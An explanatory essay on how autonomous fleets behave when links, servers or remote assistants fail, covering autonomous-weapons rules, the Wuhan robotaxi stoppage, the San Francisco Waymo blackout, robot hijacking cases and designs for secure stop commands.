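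Russia's delegate argued more broadly at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the negative effects of using force, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

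The Red Cross bases its objections partly on how militaries use autonomous weapons now. It noted in a 2025 paper that human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene, and that militaries use most of them only where there are no civilians, or take steps to keep civilians out. Ships, for example, carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches. Jamming can prevent that supervision, and attacks far behind the front make it harder to keep civilians away.

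The ICRC (2026) wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, but it would limit their targets and the duration, scale and area of their use. It would also require that people supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons leave gaps in accountability. Being unable to recall a drone could widen these gaps. If a drone killed civilians who had arrived after its link failed, the commander could say the target was lawful at launch, and the manufacturer could say the drone had worked as designed.

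These objections are strongest against weapons that search for their own targets over long periods. They are harder to apply to a drone that flies alone for less than a minute toward a vehicle its pilot has chosen. But the same hardware can do both, so an army could turn one into the other with a software update.

### The US rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense once had an explicit rule about what an armed drone could do when its link failed. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) applied the rule to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It required designers of such weapons for unmanned vehicles to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and attack new targets by itself. The weapon could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

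That clause is missing from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, but the change is smaller than it looks. The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A drone that started choosing its own targets when it lost contact would have such a mode. Three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding, unless another exemption applied, such as the one for some supervised defensive weapons.

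The 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its clause, so under both versions officials could permit a weapon to choose new targets after losing its link. The 2023 text lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which a war with heavy jamming might well create.

Another rule in the directive works without a link. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost contact can't get that input, so it has to break off once it reaches either limit. The 2012 version mentioned only time.

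The Department of Defense directive also requires that operators be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. It lists jamming among the possible causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, though this doesn't require ruling out attacks altogether. The directive doesn't specify how an operator should deactivate a weapon that can't receive the order.

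### Limits that work without a link

A clock on the drone can end a mission after a set time, and software can confine the drone to an area, a type of target or a single attack. The battery also limits the drone, but only loosely. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second and has 20 minutes of battery can reach any point within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A three-minute time limit would reduce that area to 64 square kilometres, and a boundary 2 kilometres from the launch point would reduce it to 13 square kilometres. A drone that landed and waited beside a road would use much less power, so it might stay dangerous for far longer than 20 minutes.

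A time limit is probably the most reliable of these limits, because the drone needs only its own clock to obey it. To obey a boundary, the drone has to know where it is, and a spoofer can feed it a false position so that it crosses the boundary without detecting it. The drone can check its position by tracking its own movements or comparing camera images with a map, though both methods have errors. A cautious designer would have the drone end the mission when it can't be sure it is inside the boundary. But then the enemy could stop it by jamming satellite navigation, and onboard autonomy was meant to remove that vulnerability to jamming.

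The rules on landmines are a precedent for limits of this kind. The Red Cross describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a sensor sets them off and nobody chooses the victim. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

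If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days, and up to 10 after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first only just meets its limit, the backup must work in at least 99% of cases. A drone could have the same arrangement, with a timer that ends the flight and a separate circuit that disarms the warhead.

The mine rules also show the weakness of time limits, because a mine set to switch itself off next month can still kill a child today. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty therefore bans all anti-personnel mines, including self-deactivating ones, for the states that join it. A time limit on a drone would likewise shorten the period in which it could do harm without affecting whom it harmed during that period.

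Limits that work without a link are also difficult to enforce. An enemy can't easily inspect the timer in a drone's software, and a commander whose drones keep shutting down just short of their targets has a reason to lengthen it.

### What states agreed in Geneva

States have been discussing such limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, said that states should limit the target types, duration, area and number of a weapon's autonomous attacks. It said states should also ensure that they can deactivate weapons in time "and/or" build in mechanisms for the weapons to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A timer that deactivates the weapon would be enough to satisfy that wording, so a state could use a weapon that nobody could recall.

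The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *The 128 States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2026) called this a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the text required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them. Austria was less satisfied. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

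The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. JURIST reports that the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

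The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control, according to the ICRC (2026).

Negotiators still have to settle what "control" means once a weapon is in flight. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the experts' references to control should not mean constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a drone that nobody could call off might still count as under human control if a person had chosen its target and set its limits before launch.

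## When the central system fails

A fleet can lose its central system without being attacked. Servers crash, satellite networks go down, and human assistants sometimes get more requests than they can handle. Machines that share these servers, networks or staff then tend to stop together, even if each machine is working properly. Between August 2025 and March 2026, a server or link failure stopped driverless taxis in Wuhan, a network failure left US Navy boats adrift, and a shortage of human assistants held up driverless taxis in San Francisco.

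### The taxis that stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, and police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

The police said only that numerous cars had stopped and could not move, that nobody was hurt, and that the cause seemed to be a "system failure", which they were still investigating. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer added that the doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare to get out into heavy traffic.

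Lu Guanggu was one of the passengers stranded when Baidu's robotaxis failed in Wuhan. Lu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue".

Chinese media went further than the police. In July ifeng reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. It also reported several rear-end collisions. Soon after the stoppage, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had already thought that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a breakdown in communication with the central system, not a fault in the driving software. This explanation is plausible,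 and the recorded message supports it, but a faulty update sent to every car could also have stopped them at once.

By early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the failure or said what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. It is therefore unclear whether the servers failed or only the cars' link to them. The difference matters for prevention, because a backup server doesn't help if the cars can't reach it.

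Lu's car eventually pulled off the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded, so it could drive by then. If it could have done so from the start, the main problem was how Baidu had programmed its cars to react to a lost connection. But the connection may have returned in the meantime, or someone at Baidu may have helped the car to move.

Whether passengers got help was a matter of luck. One reached an agent through the emergency button within seconds, learned of a network fault, and got out. ifeng reported in August that another pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. A fleet-wide failure leads many passengers to call at once, so the help line is likely to fail when they need it.

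### A halt for the whole industry

The stoppage also affected companies whose cars had kept working. In April China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated cars, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three agencies, including the industry ministry, called in officials from cities with driverless taxis and told local governments to review their programmes.

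During the halt, companies could not add driverless taxis to their fleets, start new pilots or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not verify this at the time, but the later reports that permits had resumed support it. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* says that some cities were issuing permits again and that Momenta got one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. Permits were back in force by 23 July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

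Baidu took longer to resume service in Wuhan. It suspended the service across the city on 1 April, and 100 days after the stoppage most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. In early August people could again book rides in three districts. FintecDaily reported that customers in one district completed trips, while customers in another waited a long time without getting a car.

In November, local officials said that Apollo Go was testing on roads in one development zone to prepare for a phased restart of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Baidu's terms of use, updated in August, now list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that customers accept when they order a ride.

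### The boats that lost their network

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when the Starlink satellite network failed worldwide. About two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour, out of contact with their operators. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation based partly on internal Navy documents, reports that officials realised they had a single point of failure, one component whose loss disables the whole fleet.

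An hour adrift did little harm during a test, but it could matter elsewhere. In a current of half a metre per second, a boat would drift 1.8 kilometres in that time. (The figures in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative.)

A network that is still running can also have too little capacity to control a fleet reliably. In April 2025, Starlink had trouble carrying all the data needed to control several boats and flying drones during tests. A Navy safety report said that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and it also cited problems with radios and a network system from two other suppliers. Each added machine uses more of the shared capacity, so it makes sense to reserve some for stop commands or send them over a separate radio.

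Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, thinks the Navy should accept the risk because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. That is a good argument for making Starlink the main link, but a weaker one for having no backup, especially since SpaceX can also cut terminals off on purpose, as it did to Russian forces.

### The assistants who could not keep up

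The San Francisco case is the best documented of these failures because both Waymo and the city had to answer questions from a state regulator. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it then waits for an answer. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. So they could generally handle the junctions, and the trouble began when they requested confirmation faster than the staff could give it.

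The times below come from the electricity company, as reported by Smart Cities Dive; Waymo's response to the regulator (2026); and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power cut began |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaked, and Waymo began recalling cars because its own sites had lost power |
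| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatched an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delayed by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its taxi service and tried to park or recall its cars faster |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received more reports of stopped driverless cars than at any other time |

Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some accounts wrongly treat these as 1,593 separate cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

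People had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency workers moved a car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city found at least four such cases and suspects there were more, because its crews were too busy to record them all.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately. Lurie said the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

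### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's changes

Waymo later said that its remote staff had received too many requests during the blackout to answer promptly. Outside experts had first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile-phone network and with it the cars' link to those staff. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who has also disputed how Waymo describes its remote staff, suspected from the start that they had too many requests. In Fortune he called the episode an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and he asked what would happen in an earthquake.

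Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests. In a widespread outage, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told city supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not give the supervisors numbers.

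The software changes should work well in the next blackout, but they mostly deal with dark traffic lights. An earthquake would also leave rubble, crowds and damaged roads, and Waymo can't remove every reason for a car to ask for help. The company uses human assistants partly because its software can misjudge a situation. If it lets cars cross dark intersections without asking, it has to accept any mistakes the assistants would have prevented.

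### How the queue grows

A blackout can leave most of a fleet's cars stuck even if the company normally has enough staff. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. During the blackout, each car drives for 10 minutes, then requests help and stands still until it gets an answer.

The assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Each answer releases a car for 10 minutes of driving, so only about 200 cars are moving at any moment, and the other 600 are stuck. When all the assistants are busy, the time a car waits before one of them turns to it is

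wait = N × s / c − t − s

where N is the number of cars, s is the time each request takes, c is the number of assistants and t is how long a car drives between requests. Here the wait is 800 × 1 / 20 − 10 − 1, or 29 minutes.

If each car requests help only once per hour of driving, the formula gives a negative number, so no lasting queue forms. The fleet then makes about 13 requests a minute, and the same 20 assistants can answer almost all of them immediately.

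| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars stuck or getting help | Wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 787 | 13 | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 200 | 9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 400 | 19 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 600 | 29 minutes |

The assistants can keep up as long as cars drive for at least 39 minutes between requests. Below that, each minute less of driving adds a minute to the wait. A company that looked only at ordinary days would see its assistants idle a third of the time and have little reason to hire more.

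The queue also builds quickly. When the blackout begins, 800 moving cars make 80 requests a minute and the assistants answer 20. After 10 minutes about 380 cars are stuck, and after 20 minutes about 520. A manager who takes half an hour to notice the problem and agree on a response is too late to prevent most of the queue.

This supports Koopman's argument for suspending the service early. If each car requests help every 10 minutes, 20 assistants can look after 220 cars, of which 200 will be driving at any moment, the same number as if all 800 stayed on the road. Parking the other 580 at the first sign of trouble would therefore lose almost no trips, and those cars would stand at the kerb instead of in junctions. The company would need at least 73 assistants to keep all 800 cars going.

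Suspending the service late helps much less, because cars returning to a depot have to cross the same dark junctions and may make the same requests. That may be one reason the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Some reports may also have been about cars that had already been stopped for a while.

Real queues can be worse than this one. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. He also suspects that driverless-car companies generally handle such surges poorly, which could create "spiraling delays". If untangling the cars doubled the time per request to two minutes, only 100 of the 800 cars in the example would be driving, and the wait would be 68 minutes.

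Waymo has said how many assistants it has on duty, but not how often its cars asked for help during the blackout or how long they waited, so nobody outside the company can put real numbers into the formula. The company also declined to tell supervisors how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would be able to respond faster, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

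### What backups can and can't do

A second server protects against the failure of the first, but less so when one fault can disable both. Backups often run the same software, for example, so one bad update can take down both servers. Suppose each server is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the two fail independently, both are down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each server's downtime has a cause that also affects the other, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. The second server is still worth having in that case, but it reduces the time without a working server by a factor of about 10, rather than the 1,000 it would achieve if failures were independent.

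A backup also has to take over before the machines react to losing contact. If cars stop after 10 seconds without contact and the backup needs 30 seconds to start, the whole fleet stops anyway.

A fleet with backup servers can be harder to shut down on purpose, as can a swarm that replaces its leader. If an operator switches off the first server, the second may take over and keep renewing the machines' expiring permissions. The operator needs a way to stop both servers, or to signal to the backup that the first was switched off intentionally.

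A second network would have suited the Navy, since its boats and control stations were apparently working. A boat could carry a radio for a different satellite service, or one that reaches the shore directly. Two mobile-phone networks are a less reliable combination for cars in a city, because a blackout can disable the masts of both. Smith asked whether Waymo uses several mobile networks or any alternative to them.

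### Dividing the fleet into regions

A company can also give each region its own servers. If one central server fails once a year, it might stop 1,000 cars at once. Ten regional servers that each fail once a year would stop the same total number of cars, but only 100 at a time, which tow trucks and police can handle much more easily. The regions can still fail together if they all receive the same update at the same moment or use the same satellite network.

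Dividing up the assistants is harder to justify. Suppose the 800 cars are spread evenly over four cities, and a blackout hits one of them. Each car there asks for help every 10 minutes, while cars in the other cities ask once an hour. If each city has its own five assistants, about 150 cars are stuck in the blacked-out city, each waiting 29 minutes for help, and the other cities are barely affected. If all 20 assistants serve one queue, the wait is only about 7 minutes, but it applies in every city, so about 90 cars are stuck in the blacked-out city and another 70 in the other three.

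About 160 cars are stuck or getting help whether the cities share one pool of assistants or keep separate pools. I expect most city officials would prefer a shared pool when their own city has a blackout and separate pools when another city does. A reasonable compromise is to reserve a few assistants for each city and let the rest help wherever the queue is longest.

### A car that needs no answer

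| Protection | If the servers fail | If the network fails | If assistants are overwhelmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup servers | Helps, unless both share the fault | No help | No help |
| Second network | No help | Helps, unless both fail together | No help |
| Regional division | Limits the failure to one region | Helps only if regions use different networks | Protects other regions |
| Onboard fallback | Moves machines out of the way | Moves machines out of the way | Moves machines out of the way |

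Onboard fallback is the only one of these that helps in all three situations, because the machine can act without whichever part of the system is unavailable. A car that could pull over by itself, as China's new safety standard will require, would not have blocked an elevated road in Wuhan. In San Francisco, a car that had waited a minute for an answer could have looked for a kerb to stop at.

Smith argues that a car belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for a remote assistant in a way that a human driver wouldn't. This seems fair, because a car that can't clear a junction without an answer from a remote person depends on that person, even if it needs an answer only occasionally.

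A car in gridlock may not be able to pull over, and 100 cars looking for somewhere to park on the same few streets would soon fill them. Backups are therefore still useful for keeping the fleet running, and onboard fallback limits the harm when the backups fail.

### Stops that nobody chose

The fleets stopped in all of these cases, which is partly reassuring for anyone who might need to shut one down. If the Chinese reports are right, deliberately disconnecting Baidu's cloud would have had the same result. But nobody chose when or where the cars and boats would stop. Baidu's passengers ended up on an elevated road at night, and a Waymo car was in front of an ambulance.

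An operator who plans a shutdown can do much better by keeping the central system running a little longer. The operator can first stop accepting new trips, then send the cars to places where they can park, and switch off the servers only when the cars have arrived. This requires working servers, a working network and enough assistants, so it has to begin before they fail. Waymo attempted something similar at 5:55 p.m., after its assistants had been falling behind for almost an hour, and dispatchers were still phoning about its cars two hours later.

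Most of the San Francisco stops were also temporary. The cars were waiting for an answer from an assistant and drove on when it came. An operator who wanted them to stay stopped could not have relied on the shortage of assistants, because it would have held each car only until its turn in the queue.

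## Hijacked controls and shared software

A hijacker can give a fleet new instructions and may also be able to prevent the owner from shutting it down, whereas an accidental failure usually stops the fleet or leaves it following the instructions it already has.

### Losing a few machines or all of them

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, and hijackers have a 1% chance each year of taking over each one, independently of the others. (The figures here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.) The fleet loses 10 machines a year on average. It loses more than 20 in fewer than one year in 600, and the chance of losing all 1,000 in a year is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

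Now suppose one central server controls all 1,000 machines, and hijackers have a 1% chance each year of taking over the server. The average loss is still 10 machines a year, but the fleet loses all 1,000 at once, about once every 100 years on average.

The second pattern is worse if harm grows faster than the number of machines, which seems likely for cars. Police can deal with ten hijacked cars one by one, but a thousand could block every main road in a city and keep the police from getting through. If harm grew with the square of the number of machines, the centrally controlled fleet would do about 90 times as much harm on average.

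On the other hand, a company can guard one server much better than 1,000 robots that stand in streets and gardens, where anyone can take one apart. If good security cut the server's risk to 0.1% a year, the average loss would fall to one robot a year, though a successful hijacker would still get all 1,000.

### The hidden centre of an onboard fleet

Robots with onboard autonomy can still be hijacked together. Machines of the same model usually run the same software, so they share its flaws, and they may also accept the same password. They generally get new software from one update server, which can replace the program that makes their decisions. Whoever controls that server can control the fleet, even if the server has never sent a steering command.

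| Fleet of 1,000 machines | Average loss per year | Chance of losing all in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent machines, 1% risk each | 10 | Practically zero |
| One control server, 1% risk | 10 | 1% |
| Independent machines, 1% risk each, plus one update server, 1% risk | About 20 | 1% |

The last row describes most onboard fleets better than the first does. Moving the driving decisions onto each machine removes only one of the ways to lose the whole fleet. That doesn't make central control safer, since a centrally controlled fleet normally has an update server and vulnerable machines too.

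Robot vacuums find their own way around a room, but a flaw in the manufacturer's servers can still expose thousands of them at once. In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a video-game controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers accepted proof that he owned one vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000, in 24 countries. He could view strangers' cameras, switch on their microphones and compile plans of their homes, but he reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

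A similar flaw in Yarbo's garden robots was more dangerous because some of them carry mowing blades. Every Yarbo robot had the same administrator password, and the security researcher Andreas Makris mapped over 11,000 of the robots. In May 2026, from Germany, he took control of a 200-pound mower nearly 6,000 miles away and drove it onto a reporter who had volunteered to lie in front of it (Landymore, in *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*).

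In *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA explains that Yarbo's cloud did not check which robots a user was entitled to command, so any one valid credential could give access to the entire fleet. Changing the password would therefore not have been enough. CISA knew of no malicious use. Yarbo's co-founder accepted that the core findings were accurate and promised each robot its own credentials. The company has since said that the key improvements are in place.

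### Hijackings that spread between robots

Some attacks can spread through a fleet without a server. In September 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that allows this in the Bluetooth connection of four models made by the Chinese company Unitree, two humanoid and two four-legged. An infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Makris added that an attacker could block the usual repair by preventing a robot from installing new software.

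Unitree said that month that it had completed most of the fixes. But another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, later found new flaws in its G1 humanoid that could also let an infection spread from robot to robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so it's unclear how far an infection would spread in practice.

How far an infection spreads depends mainly on how many other robots each one infects before someone repairs it. If each infects two, one hijacked robot can lead to more than 1,000 after nine rounds, as long as enough uninfected robots are nearby. If each has a 50% chance of infecting one other robot, the outbreak ends after reaching two robots on average, including the first. Turning off Bluetooth and isolating the robots' Wi-Fi, as the security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches recommends for Unitree's robots, therefore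 helps even if it doesn't block every route. A swarm can't isolate its robots from one another this way because they need to exchange messages to coordinate.

An operator could also run different software on each half of the fleet. If each version had an independent 1% risk a year, the chance of losing the whole fleet would fall from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance of losing at least half would rise to about 2%. The operator would have to write, test and repair two versions of the software, which is probably why few would choose this.

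### What a manufacturer can reach

Sometimes the update server belongs to a manufacturer that the operator doesn't fully trust. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old Dutch VDL that can't receive remote updates.

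Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer Yutong could reach the battery and power controls of its bus over the mobile-phone network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that it had ever done so.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said its data unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that it updates a bus only with the operator's approval (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). This doesn't fully answer Ruter's concern about the power supply, because a bus without power can't drive even if nobody touches its motor controls. A British inquiry also found remote disabling technically possible but saw no evidence of sabotage, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary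 from the Singapore research institute RSIS ("OTA" means over-the-air).

The risk is not specific to Chinese buses. Sustainable Bus points out that other manufacturers, including Mercedes, also sell buses with remote updates.

Remote disabling can also help the rightful owner. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. In *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN that the troops moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. Their source for the lock was one unnamed local contact, who also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants to help them bypass it.

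If that account is right, the lock worked, at least for a while, on machines that people drive. Whoever can lock a stolen harvester can probably lock one that a farmer is using, so farmers have to trust whoever holds that power and everyone who might steal it.

### An attack made of ordinary requests

An attacker can sometimes disrupt a fleet without breaking into anything. In July 2025, Riley Walz got 50 people to order Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning and charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist (2025). Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, an August article in Fortune, treats the pile-up as a cybersecurity problem.

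Better passwords would not have prevented this, because every order came from a real customer. Waymo's system handled each order correctly, but the orders together caused the trouble. Walz compared it to the end of a big concert.

The obvious defence is to limit how many cars the system sends to one street. A limit would sometimes deny rides to real concertgoers, but it would also protect against software faults that send too many cars to one place. The prank's participants paid $5 each for missed rides, or $250 in total, so such fees are unlikely to deter someone who seriously wants to block a street.

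### Why the stop system is a target

An attacker who can send stop commands can halt a fleet. A hijacker would instead want to block or alter the owner's stop commands to keep the fleet running, because the owner will try to stop it as soon as the hijacking becomes obvious.

When permissions expire, an attacker cannot keep the machines running by blocking the operator's signals, because the machines stop if they receive no renewal. But an attacker who steals the key that authorises renewals can keep issuing them after the operator has stopped sending them. Each machine can be set to require renewals from two separate servers with different keys, and to stop if either server's renewals cease, so that an attacker has to steal both keys. This causes more unwanted stops. If each server is down for nine hours a year, the fleet loses about 18 hours instead of nine.

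An attack on the issuer of permissions can also cause unwanted stops, as happened to customers of the US company Intoxalock in March 2026. Intoxalock makes breathalysers that prevent a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. The devices need regular calibration at a service centre (every 25 to 30 days for some drivers in Connecticut), so each calibration works like an expiring permission.

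After a cyberattack on 14 March, Intoxalock paused some of its systems as a precaution and could not calibrate its vehicle breathalyzers. Cars due for calibration would not start. On 18 March the company began granting 10-day extensions, and by 22 March it had resumed normal service, CT Mirror (2026) reported. Intoxalock has about 150,000 customers in 46 states, and the failure stranded thousands of them, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026).

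Long permissions protected most of the company's customers. The company estimated that 7 to 10% of its 6,000 customers in Connecticut, or about 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration during the first week. If the permissions had lasted five seconds, every car would have been affected almost at once. But a month-long permission is nearly useless for stopping a machine in an emergency.

The extensions were a sensible fix, but they also created another way to keep a car running. A fleet operator who plans emergency extensions should protect them as carefully as ordinary renewals.

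A poorly protected control channel can let an attacker either force a machine to stop or prevent it from stopping. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that forged commands on the weakly protected radio link between the two ends of a train could stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

### Signed and timestamped commands

A digital signature lets a robot check that a command came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The robot stores only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Someone who takes one robot apart therefore learns nothing that would let them command the others, whereas finding a shared password would let them do so.

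A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine renewal and sending it again later. Adding a timestamp prevents this if the machine rejects old messages. But if a machine rejects anything more than 10 seconds old and its clock is 15 seconds fast, it will ignore every genuine stop command as too old.

An old renewal is more dangerous than an old stop command, so a machine could reject renewals more than a few seconds old but accept stop commands that are several minutes old. However, someone could then replay a recorded stop command to halt the machine again just after it restarts.

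Requiring signatures also prevents anyone without the key from stopping the fleet by command. If the only copy is on a failed server or in a safe in a burning building, a genuine stop command may come too late. A spare key solves this problem but increases the risk of theft.

Signatures would not have fixed the DJI flaw, because Azdoufal's credential was genuine. The servers failed to check which vacuums the credential covered. A secure system has to verify both who sent a command and whether that person may send it to that machine.

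### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve a command protects against a corrupt employee or a stolen account. Suppose five employees can command the fleet, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of being corrupt. If any of them can act alone, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is corrupt. Requiring two approvals lowers the risk to about 0.1%, the chance that at least two are corrupt. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the same fraudulent email could deceive several colleagues.

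In an emergency, the second person may be asleep or on another call. If each employee has a 90% chance of answering within a minute, two named people will both answer 81% of the time. If any two of five employees can approve, the chance that at least two answer rises to 99.95%. Even then, if the second approval takes two minutes, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels another 1.8 kilometres.

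For many fleets, one person should be able to stop the machines, but restarting them, extending their permissions or changing their software should require two people. This makes a genuine stop faster but increases the risk of a malicious or mistaken one. The tradeoff is good for warehouse robots, which can stand still safely, but worse for a fleet of drones over a city, because landing them all at once is itself dangerous.

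### A channel that can only stop

A designer can limit the damage from a hijacked stop channel by giving it no other function. The receiver on each machine would accept only an order to put the machine in its safe state and would have no way to steer it or change its software, so an attacker who took over the channel could only halt the fleet.

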